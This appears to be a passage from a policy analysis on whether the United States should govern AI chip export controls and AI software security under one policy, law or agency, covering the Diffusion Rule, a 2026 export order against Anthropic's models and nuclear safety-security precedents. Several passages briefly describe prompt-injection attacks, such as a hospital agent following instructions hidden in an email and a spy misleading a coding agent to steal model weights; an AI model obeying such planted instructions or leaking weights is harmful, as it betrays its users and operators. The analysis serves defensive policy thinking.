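The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was supposed to produce a more detailed document. In February 2026 he told an industry conference that his office was writing an AI security policy framework with the White House science office. According to Washington Technology's *White House cyber shop is crafting AI security policy framework*, the aim was to build security into American AI technology stacks, and Cairncross gave no completion date. His office doesn't appear to have published it. The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which the administration released in March, is a separate document that mostly covers matters such as child protection, copyright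 and overriding state laws.

If the security framework does appear, it will probably be voluntary. CyberScoop reports that Cairncross said the administration had tried to avoid making the June executive order on new models regulatory. A hospital could still use a voluntary framework to decide what to ask of a supplier, but the framework would do little about a chip broker who lies on an export form.

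A strategy document may matter less than having someone in the White House who is willing to give instructions. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed BIS's November 2026 rule on rented chips. That rule is in force, and none of the three documents led to as much on chip exports by itself. But an arrangement that depends on particular officials can end when they leave.

### Linked conditions in the Diffusion Rule

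The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most detailed American attempt to make hardware exports depend on security. BIS can block chip exports to a data centre in Jakarta, for example, even though it can't post guards there. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says it was essential to work with companies and foreign governments on security and trust standards while they built their AI industries.

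The rule limited how much computing power most countries could import. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) puts the basic allowance at 790,000,000 TPP per country from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. A government that offered suitable security assurances could get up to twice as much.

Data-centre operators could get chips outside that allowance by becoming "validated end users", which BIS approves in advance so that they don't need a licence for each shipment. There were two kinds:

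- **Universal status** was for companies based in the United States or 18 close allies and partners, and let them build in most of the world. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs at home.
- **National status** was for companies based elsewhere, except in Macau and arms-embargoed countries such as China. It covered data centres in one named country, with a separate limit for each company, and required an arrangement between that country's government and Washington.

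In return, operators had to accept security conditions. The text published by BIS runs from server-room windows to the disposal of old chips:

- The data centre had to meet controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the American standard for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year.
- The core server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.
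- The operator had to vet everyone with access. It couldn't give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.
- Chips had to travel with a documented chain of custody. The operator had to inspect them on arrival and report theft or tampering within 30 days.
- Twice a year, the operator had to give BIS a count of its chips at each site. It couldn't pass them to Chinese companies without permission.

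An operator that broke these conditions could lose its status worldwide and, with it, its supply of chips. Failing to vet a technician could therefore have led to export restrictions on the operator.

Some of the strictest conditions protected model weights. They applied to unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Operators had to store those weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through every interface that could reach them. If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts. For a one-terabyte file, the speed at which this rule begins to apply is:

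1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second

That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, so this condition would have affected most of the ways staff normally move files.

The rule also touched on prompt injection. It required data-centre operators to follow an NSA guide to deploying AI systems, which recommends checking inputs for malicious content and mentions prompt injection as an example. But a company that rented chips from an operator to run a badly designed email agent had no such duty of its own.

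### What the rule's abandonment shows

BIS (2025) gave exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Operators had a year, until 15 January 2026, to meet the paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, so no data centre had to meet these conditions. Nobody knows how many operators would have accepted them, what they would have cost, or whether the assessors would have caught a dishonest operator.

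The main complaints were about other parts of the rule. BIS's objection that the rule reduced dozens of countries to second-tier status was about the import limits. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia had opposed the rule from the start. The company had an obvious commercial reason to oppose limits on its chip sales.

BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. This objection does count against linking, because tying a chip sale to guards, assessors, background checks and a treaty-like arrangement makes it complicated. Linking also made the security conditions fragile, because when BIS dropped the import limits, it dropped the security conditions too. They might have survived as separate standards, though foreign operators would have had much less reason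 to follow them.

Ending the rule by announcement also raised a legal problem. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the policy of not enforcing the rule was itself a rule, and that BIS therefore had to submit the policy to Congress.

The Trump administration has since used linked conditions. Its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China makes a licence depend partly on the buyer's security. An applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, according to the Federal Register. So the objection in May 2025 can't have been to linking itself.

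However, officials can change the conditions they attach to a chip licence. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a replacement for the Diffusion Rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March. The official agenda had described a simpler framework for the "secure deployment" of American AI abroad. But the draft would have tied chip exports to foreign investment, according to 3DTested's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relays a Reuters story. An official told Reuters that it was only an early draft. Buyers will accept only so many conditions, so demanding investment makes it harder to demand better security too.

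A future export rule could use a standard written for AI, such as NIST's draft guidance on AI data centers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, by the law firm Wiley, summarises the draft, which covers threats such as attackers intercepting traffic between sites that train a model together. NIST could update the standard without BIS having to rewrite its rule. The draft leaves out the physical site and the supply chain, so BIS would still need its own conditions on guards and shipping.

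New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that the federal government has mostly treated domestic AI data centres like any others, with no focused effort on their cybersecurity. The Diffusion Rule could have held an operator in Jakarta to a stricter standard than one in Virginia that never sought validated status, and foreign governments might reasonably ask why.

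### Selling the whole stack

Executive Order 14320 joins hardware and software by offering a reward. It directed the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to propose "full-stack" export packages containing all five layers. The government can help the chosen groups with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic support. The department began in October 2025 by asking industry how the programme should work.

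Each package must include measures to secure its models and systems, so a group can't offer only chips and leave security to the customer. This could help a country with few specialists, since the companies that supply the servers and the models would have to make them work together. But the order sets no minimum level of security. If Commerce set one when choosing packages, the programme would become a real linked condition, though a chipmaker that can sell everything it makes without a government loan could ignore it.

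The packages don't exempt a group from export controls either. A package that Commerce has chosen to promote can still need a licence from BIS, which is part of Commerce.

A full package also concentrates the buyer's risk. If the buyer's chips, cloud service and models all come from one group of American companies, a single order from the US government could interrupt several of them at once. A flaw in the group's shared software could affect every country that bought the package. A buyer could ask for the right to run another model on the same chips, but the group has little commercial reason to agree.

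### One law or one agency

Policy can combine controls in one law without assigning them all to one agency, or assign them to one agency under several laws. The 2019 defence act divided its export and supplier controls among different officials, while BIS handles both exports and some imports under separate laws. Neither arrangement provides a way to resolve conflicts between the aims.

A new law would mainly have to add rules on who decides between denying a rival, protecting a system and keeping supplies moving, and on what evidence justifies each kind of order. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows the risk of omitting these rules, because an office with a strong export power used it on a weakness that mostly needed a software fix.

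The Commerce Department is the obvious place for a single agency, but the agency would need some of the NSA's classified testing and CISA's power to give orders to civilian agencies. Commerce would also be promoting AI exports under Executive Order 14320 while deciding which exports were too dangerous. An independent agency would avoid that conflict, but it would have to recruit chip investigators and AI security engineers from offices that already have too few.

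Past mergers are not encouraging. The Department of Homeland Security combined 22 agencies in 2003, but congressional oversight remained divided. The next year, the commission on the September 11 attacks found that the department's leaders answered to 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress.

### The rented chips under each design

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia buys 2,000 H200s. It rents 800 to the Singapore subsidiary of a restricted Chinese company and the rest to hospitals whose AI agents handle patients' records.

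With only a *shared definition*, American officials would agree that the data centre, the chips and the agents all belong to the AI technology stack, but the rental would still go ahead and the hospitals would get no extra protection.

Under a *shared strategy*, the White House could have BIS write a rule on rented chips, ask intelligence agencies to trace the subsidiary's owners, and ask CAISI to publish advice on agents. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, above the November rule's threshold of 12 million, so supplying them for this rental would now require a licence. The licence requirement works only if the agencies tell BIS in time who the owners are. The hospitals could follow or ignore the advice on agents.

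*Linked conditions* would do more for the hospitals. Under the Diffusion Rule, 2,000 H200s would have exceeded the yearly allowance for small buyers, so the operator would have needed a licence or validated status. With validated status, it would have had to guard the site, vet its staff and keep usage logs, which would have protected patients' records from thieves and dishonest employees. The rule would have had little effect on the Chinese company. The operator would have needed permission to train one of the largest models for the subsidiary, but the rule expressly allowed it to rent out chips for running finished models. BIS could close that gap by combining the Diffusion Rule's security conditions with the November rule.

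The combination would create a conflict over confidential computing, which would protect the patients' records but hide the subsidiary's work. If a security office required it on every chip and an export office forbade it for the subsidiary, the operator couldn't comply with both.

A *single agency* would have to choose who must use confidential computing and who may not. It could require it for the hospitals and forbid it for large customers with unclear owners, which seems better than applying either rule to everyone. It would still have little power in Malaysia beyond its control over the chips. If a hospital's AI agent followed instructions hidden in a patient's email, the agency would have to persuade whoever built the agent to limit its permissions, which CAISI can already try to do.

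## The arguments for and against a single policy

In the Malaysian example, hospitals and a subsidiary of a restricted Chinese company rent chips in the same data centre. A supporter of a single policy would point out that one operator and one set of machines serve them all. An opponent would answer that the US government has two different aims, to keep the hospitals' systems working and to reduce the subsidiary's computing power.

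The case for a single policy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attackers choose the weakest layer of the AI technology stack.
2. A failure in one layer can undo the protection of another.
3. Agencies that each look after one layer miss risks in the others, or make them worse.
4. So one policy should govern all the layers.

### Whether attackers look for the weakest layer

Qi and colleagues, in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, write that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. They add that an attacker who controls what triggers a fault may make it occur every time, even if it would occur by chance only once in a million times, so past failure rates are a poor guide to the risk of attack.

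Suppose a spy wants a laboratory's model weights and has two ways to get them. Altering a server's firmware would cost $10 million, and misleading a coding agent that can read the weights would cost $50,000. (Both figures are invented.) The cheapest theft costs:

min($10,000,000, $50,000) = $50,000

If a hardware programme doubles the cost of the firmware attack, the cheapest theft still costs $50,000. An agency responsible only for hardware could therefore report success even though the cheapest theft costs no more than before. Brackett similarly says that policymakers and companies will have to verify the whole supply chain and not just its components.

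But this reasoning applies only when an attacker could achieve the same goal through either hardware or software. The front company wants accelerators, which it can't get by hijacking an email agent. A fraudster who plants instructions in emails doesn't need to alter firmware.

FDD thinks that hostile states work across layers. It reads supply-chain infiltration, backdoors in widely used infrastructure and malicious agent skills as consistent with a Chinese doctrine of degrading an enemy's decision-making systems before a conflict begins. That is plausible for an intelligence service, but FDD doesn't tie the malicious skills on ClawHub to any government, and ordinary criminals also had reason to upload them. The premise that attackers work across layers is sound for well-funded attackers who can reach one goal in several ways. Those goals are mostly stealing model weights and sabotaging important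 systems.

The claim that layers affect each other also holds for only some risks. A leaked model reduces the value of chip controls, as in the formula V × (1 − p), and checking a chip's location depends on firmware. But the agent that recorded a false blood pressure reading would have done so on any chip. Hardware and software officials therefore have fairly few subjects to work on together: guarding model weights, limiting distillation, checking where chips are, and deciding who may use confidential computing.

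### Whether separate agencies miss too much

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cites the September 11 attacks as a warning about poor coordination. The commission on the attacks concluded that the government had the intelligence to anticipate them, but that it was split among agencies. Something similar could happen with AI if, for example, a bank traced a hijacked agent to proxy accounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security already knew from a smuggling case, and neither learned what the other had found.

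There is better evidence that officials working on one problem can make another worse. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 countries on exports of arms and dual-use goods, added controls on "intrusion software" to restrict hacking tools. Katie Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording was broad enough to also cover reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A defender could have needed an export licence to warn a foreign colleague about a flaw. The American technical experts negotiated for years before winning exemptions for defensive work.

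The countries fixed that mistake without merging anything, by bringing people who understood defence into the talks, though late. Having experts nearby also does not guarantee that anyone will consult them. Moussouris, who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee on information systems, writes that nobody expected the department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. BIS and CAISI were both already part of Commerce when it issued the order.

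A single framework can also overlook a whole class of risk. The US Food and Drug Administration had authority over the whole medical device and already had rules on managing device risks, but manufacturers did not account for hackers until explicitly told to. As Qi and colleagues point out, the agency had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers considered cybersecurity. Congress added a legal requirement in 2022.

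### One policy, or agencies that talk to each other

Three of the sources most sympathetic to these premises recommend much less than a merger. Egan and colleagues say that no single agency can manage the full range of AI's national security risks. They would make CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and add a working group run by the National Security Council and the White House science office. FDD wants a task force under the science office to update existing security standards, not "to invent a new security philosophy". Brackett would leave general cybersecurity to established bodies and give AI-specific problems to specialists such as CAISI.

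The proposed working group has a precedent in the Cyber Response Group, which a presidential memorandum set up in 2016. Senior officials from across the national security agencies meet there regularly, so they have usually dealt with each other before an emergency. In a serious incident they can form a smaller group to run the response, as they did after the SolarWinds attack.

A working group is good at passing on information, which answers much of the worry about separate agencies, but it is less good at settling disputes in which both sides already know the facts. If two agencies disagree over confidential computing, for example, another meeting may not resolve the conflict, so somebody has to be able to overrule one of them. The premises therefore justify shared information, joint work on a few subjects, and a person or office with the authority to decide. Putting chip inspectors and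 prompt-injection researchers under one law goes further than the premises justify, because most of each group's work doesn't affect the other.

The opposing case is longer:

1. Denial and protection have different aims.
2. Chip rules treat countries differently, while a fixed vulnerability helps everyone.
3. Hardware changes over years and software over days.
4. Fixing flaws needs openness, while denial needs exclusion.
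5. A broad term such as "AI security" dilutes priorities or stretches legal powers.
6. So hardware and software should have separate policies.

### When the aims conflict

An official told to pursue both denial and protection will sometimes have to do one badly.

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw in the firmware of an accelerator that American hospitals use and that smugglers have also taken to China. An official responsible for protecting American systems would want the manufacturer to patch every chip. An official responsible for keeping chips out of China might prefer to keep the flaw secret, because it could help American agencies find or disrupt the smuggled ones. Under separate policies, this conflict would remain, and whichever office heard about the flaw first would decide for both.

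This is a good reason to decide such cases in one place, and the United States already does so for a similar problem. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, representatives of ten departments and agencies, including Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security, decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret for intelligence work. The agencies represent different interests and keep their own responsibilities, so decisions can be made in one place without being handed to a single agency.

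A single policy could lead officials to consistently favour one aim. Qi and colleagues warn that treating safety and security as one subject can lead to either being neglected. They searched the technical report on Meta's Llama 2 model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, but the same risk applies to denial and protection. An office may prefer export bans, which it can impose quickly, to work on agents' permissions, which takes years.

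Brackett would deal with a related conflict by making export controls part of a broader industrial policy, so that officials setting the controls consider the harm to American companies and allies. That seems right, as long as the officials also write down which aim they sacrificed, so that others can tell later whether they weighed the aims or ignored one.

### Rules for some countries, fixes for all

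Chip restrictions are useful only if they keep chips from some people, whereas a software fix can be useful without excluding anyone. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one version of Firefox. Everyone who installed the update benefited, including people in countries under an arms embargo.

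Peter Swire, a Georgia Tech professor who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, argues in the same article that America's security also depends on foreigners' defences. Banks are connected, so an attacker can enter an American system through a weaker partner abroad. "If major European banks go down, that hurts the United States," he says. On this view, a nationality test makes little sense for a tool that finds flaws in bank software.

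The contrast between hardware and software policy is weaker than it first looks. Protecting a model's weights is a software task meant to keep people out. A rule against distillation by Chinese laboratories treats countries differently without involving a shipment. Better firmware checks on servers are a hardware measure that would help buyers everywhere. The objection applies to combining denial with protection, so a government could accept it completely and still put chip tampering and prompt injection in the same protection policy.

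Measures a state takes for its own security can also help other countries. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) gives the example of a government that makes AI companies guard their weights so that China can't copy them. The same protections keep the weights from criminals and terrorists, which benefits other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with biological weapons, where states first ended their own programmes for national security reasons and negotiated a treaty afterwards. But they warn that competition between states can make everyone less cautious, and a policy focused on winning a race would be less likely to produce such benefits.

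### Years and days

Egan and colleagues say that a typical federal rule takes two to three years from proposal to final version. In the 180 days between a January 2025 presidential order and the AI Action Plan it commissioned, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled. A two-year rulemaking takes about four times as long as that. Planning can also be slow. Egan and colleagues say the National Cyber Incident Response Plan went eight years after 2016 without a substantive revision.

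This objection would be close to decisive only if a single policy required a single timetable. The connected-vehicle rule already gives hardware and software different deadlines, and a law can leave technical tests to an office that updates them. Egan and colleagues also want officials to prepare "playbooks" before a crisis, listing which powers the government could use against a given danger and how to keep senior decision-makers informed about it. An official with such a playbook can act within days without first having to work out the legal basis.

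Hardware supply chains can also change quickly. A chip factory takes years to build, but a smuggler can register a new front company in a week and a data centre can change customers overnight. Some software advice lasts much longer than any model. The principle of least privilege, for example, is decades older than AI agents. The difference in pace between hardware and software is a reason to keep lists of attacks and passing scores out of statutes, but it is a weaker argument against a common strategy that agencies can revise.

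### Openness and exclusion

People who fix software need to share what they find. Moussouris argues that defenders must be able to ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at defence. She expects foreign and openly released models to catch up within months, so attackers would lose little. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* adds that many of the developers who keep widely used software safe are not US citizens. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of practitioners also called the export controls misguided.

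Swire compares the June order with the encryption rules of the early 1990s, when the United States treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. Companies could sell strong encryption at home but not abroad, until the Clinton administration loosened many of the rules later in the decade. In 2015, about 15 years after the government gave up this denial policy, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the weak "export-grade" encryption that the rules had encouraged. The policy had left users everywhere, including Americans, less secure.

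Protecting software also involves some secrecy. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the software maker first and the public only after a patch is ready. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave powerful tools to selected defenders before anyone else. Defenders already exclude people for a limited time and a stated purpose. Export officials could limit their restrictions in a similar way by writing exemptions for defensive work into a control from the start. The Wassenaar countries did this only after years of argument. An export office is unlikely to get those exemptions right alone, so the need for openness is partly an argument for involving both export officials and defenders.

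A related objection concerns enforcement. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because officials track goods by inventories and serial numbers. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* points out that export controls have long covered more than physical goods. Both claims can be true, because a law can cover something that officials have no practical way to stop. But the speed of the June shutdown shows that R Street is wrong to require a physical chokepoint. A more useful test is whether anyone can still withhold the technology. A manufacturer can withhold a chip before delivery and a company can withhold a hosted model at any time, but nobody can recall an openly released model once people have copied it.

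### A term that is too broad

Brackett's warning that a broad definition dilutes priorities has become more pressing because the institutions that would do the work have grown weaker. She notes that the United States dissolved the board that investigated major cyber incidents, and that the national database of software vulnerabilities has a backlog and funding problems. Unless officials repair these institutions, she expects new AI programmes built on them to face existing obstacles.

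Separate policies can dilute effort too, because two offices may do the same work while no office handles another problem. Brackett herself thinks the lack of a clear definition will lead to redundant efforts. A government can use a broad term safely if it also publishes a short list of priorities. NSPM-11 only partly does this, since it gives agencies many tasks but sets the same few deadlines for most of them.

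The worry about legal powers has more recent evidence behind it, from two administrations:

- President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their models. Egan and colleagues record the objection that this stretched a defence law into peacetime regulation.
- The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under laws that Congress wrote with foreign adversaries in mind, according to Quartz (2026), which says no American company had received the label before. In a March ruling quoted by MacKenzie, in *Court Blocks Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Lin called the Pentagon's reasoning "an Orwellian notion". The D.C. Circuit later accepted a broader reading of one of the laws.
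- The June order against Anthropic's models expanded laws on transferring technology to cover the mere use of a model, as Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) puts it. Just Security traces the usual power to send such letters to activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction.

An advocate of a single policy can cite these same cases in its favor. In each one, officials who thought they faced an emergency had no suitable law, so they stretched a narrow one that Congress had written for something else. Harvard Law Review describes a "checkerboard of authority" in which no single set of rules squarely supports the June order. Treasury's sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them protects informational materials. The 2019 order on foreign technology was written for imports.

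Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. He notes that only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, along with protection against political favouritism. But officials could stretch a new law as well. If it let them act against any threat to "AI security", they could use it in almost any dispute with a supplier. A better law would state separately what officials must prove before they refuse a chip licence, exclude a supplier or restrict a model. These three tests could be in one statute or in separate ones.

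### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar question about safety and security for decades. In their field, safety means preventing accidents, and security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*, a 2023 report by two groups that advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says the two developed mostly independently. The September 11 attacks drew attention to security, and the 2011 Fukushima accident led to a broad re-examination of safety.

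Work on either safety or security can help or harm the other. A locked door that slows an intruder can also slow a worker trying to reach a failing pump. The advisory groups therefore want governments to consider safety and security together when they write laws and set up institutions. They also recommend a single glossary, a common process for writing standards, and training in which specialists in each field teach those in the other. Where a country has separate authorities, they ask for "effective and dedicated cooperation" without insisting on a merger.

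Some countries have gone further by having one regulator handle both nuclear safety and nuclear security. The IAEA says these regulators use both kinds of expertise in all their guides, which helps them avoid conflicting rules. The field is still working out the details, and the IAEA's director of nuclear security still speaks of the "often competing interests of both disciplines". The agency's later *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024) collects regulators' practices at power plants.

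This history supports protecting AI hardware and software jointly. The altered server and the hijacked agent resemble two dangers to one power plant, since in both cases all the defenders want the system to work properly. A common vocabulary and regular contact would take few resources, and nuclear experts recommend both even for countries that keep separate regulators.

The comparison doesn't hold for measures that deny technology to others, such as chip export controls. In the IAEA's *Interfaces and Synergies Between Nuclear Security and Safety*, Lydie Evrard, the agency's head of safety and security, says that nuclear safety and security share the objective of protecting people, society and the environment from radiation. Chip export controls and the protection of a Chinese company's servers share no such objective. The closest nuclear counterpart to chip export controls is the effort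 to stop the spread of weapons, through export rules and the inspections known as safeguards. The call to bring safety and security closer doesn't extend to safeguards, which a different department of the IAEA runs. So a single organisation can house both denial and protection, but in the IAEA different people do the work under different rules.

Nuclear plants are few, large and licensed, so a regulator can visit each one, and their designs change slowly. By contrast, anyone with a laptop can build an AI agent, and no regulator has a list of these agents.

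A single policy could also make diplomacy harder. Qi and colleagues describe how the United States found it easier to share nuclear safety techniques than security techniques, which could reveal weaknesses in its own defences. Negotiators had to separate the two carefully, especially since Russian, like Chinese, uses one word for both. American and Chinese engineers might likewise be able to discuss how to limit a hijacked agent's permissions, but they would find it harder if those discussions fell under a policy that also aimed to keep China short of chips.

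### Whether security language lowers standards

Some critics object to the security framing itself, whether governments adopt one policy or several. Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that talk of an arms race with China has led governments to accept AI systems that would fail the tests they apply to other critical technology.

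Khlaaf and West start from how engineers decide that something is safe enough. Society first chooses how much risk it will accept, and engineers then have to show that a system stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target a thousand times lower. He developed these ideas during an actual arms race. Khlaaf and West say that no comparable public decision exists for AI, so companies choose their own limits and use general tests of a model's abilities in place of evidence about a particular use. They cite a Pentagon task force on evaluating AI that ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

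They illustrate the older approach with safety integrity levels, which grade how often a protective system may fail when someone needs it. The loosest of the four levels allows failure 1 to 10 percent of the time, and the strictest 0.001 to 0.01 percent. In Anthropic's September tests, 2.05 percent of injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 with filters on, which would fall in the loosest band. An agency could do better by adding a permission check. If that check failed 1 percent of the time, and independently of the model, the combined failure rate would be:

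0.0205 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02%

That would reach the second-strictest band, but the levels were designed for equipment that fails by accident. An attacker can keep trying and look for one attack that defeats both defences, so the real figure could be much worse. The exercise still gives a buyer something specific to demand, unlike the phrase "appropriate protection mechanisms".

NSPM-11 provides some evidence for the critics' case. It tells agencies to make frontier models available "without delay" and blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum gives "lip service" to civil liberties. But the memorandum also requires rigorous testing and asks for standard test methods within 120 days. It doesn't set the passing scores, and its effect on standards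 will depend on them.

None of this counts against protecting hardware and software together. Khlaaf and West object to sacrificing standards for speed. They also say that safety and security are closely related, and they worry that commercial models bring supply-chain weaknesses into military systems.

The way governments talk about AI security bears on who should write a joint policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 American documents and statements on AI and found two ways of talking about security. One names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy. The other describes risks that ordinary regulation can manage. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, they assigned 10.67 percent of their labels to militarisation and 3.34 percent to regulation. For President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent.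 The sample is small. A defence commission will naturally write about defence, but that is also the reason to be careful about which body writes a joint policy.

Denying an adversary access to hardware requires naming that adversary, but limits on an AI agent's permissions work against prompt injection whoever the attacker is. If defence officials write one policy for both, they may bring secrecy and haste to software problems that need published standards and patient testing. A government could guard against this by setting minimum standards in public and applying them to every supplier, American or foreign.

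### How the arguments bear on the four designs

Few of these arguments favour or oppose joining hardware and software in every form. Most bear harder on some designs than on others.

| Argument | Shared definition | Shared strategy | Linked conditions | Single law or agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attackers choose the weakest layer** | Weak support | Supports | Supports, where one site holds both chips and weights | Weak support |
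| **Layers affect each other** | Weak support | Supports | Supports | Supports, but only for a few subjects |
| **Separate agencies miss risks** | Supports, if they share records | Supports | Weak support | Weak support: BIS and CAISI already share a department |
| **Conflicts need one place to decide** | No bearing | Supports, if someone can overrule an agency | Supports: somebody has to choose the conditions | Supports |
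| **Denial and protection have different aims** | No bearing | Weak objection | Opposes conditions that serve one aim at the other's expense | Opposes |
| **Fixes help everyone, chip rules don't** | No bearing | Weak objection | Opposes making fixes depend on nationality | Opposes one nationality test for everything |
| **Hardware and software change at different speeds** | No bearing | Weak objection | Opposes fixed technical conditions | Opposes technical detail in a statute |
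| **Fixing needs openness, denial needs exclusion** | No bearing | Weak objection | Opposes, unless defenders have exemptions | Opposes, unless defenders have exemptions |
| **A broad term dilutes priorities** | Opposes, unless a list of priorities comes with it | Weak objection: a strategy can rank tasks | No bearing | Opposes |
| **A broad term stretches legal powers** | Opposes, if the definition triggers powers | No bearing | Weak objection | Supports a precise law, opposes a vague one |
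| **Security framing lowers standards** | Weak objection | Opposes, if defence officials write it alone | Supports, if the conditions set a public minimum | Opposes, if a defence agency is in charge |
| **Nuclear experience** | Supports: one glossary | Supports: dedicated cooperation | No bearing | Mixed: some countries have one regulator, but safeguards stay separate |
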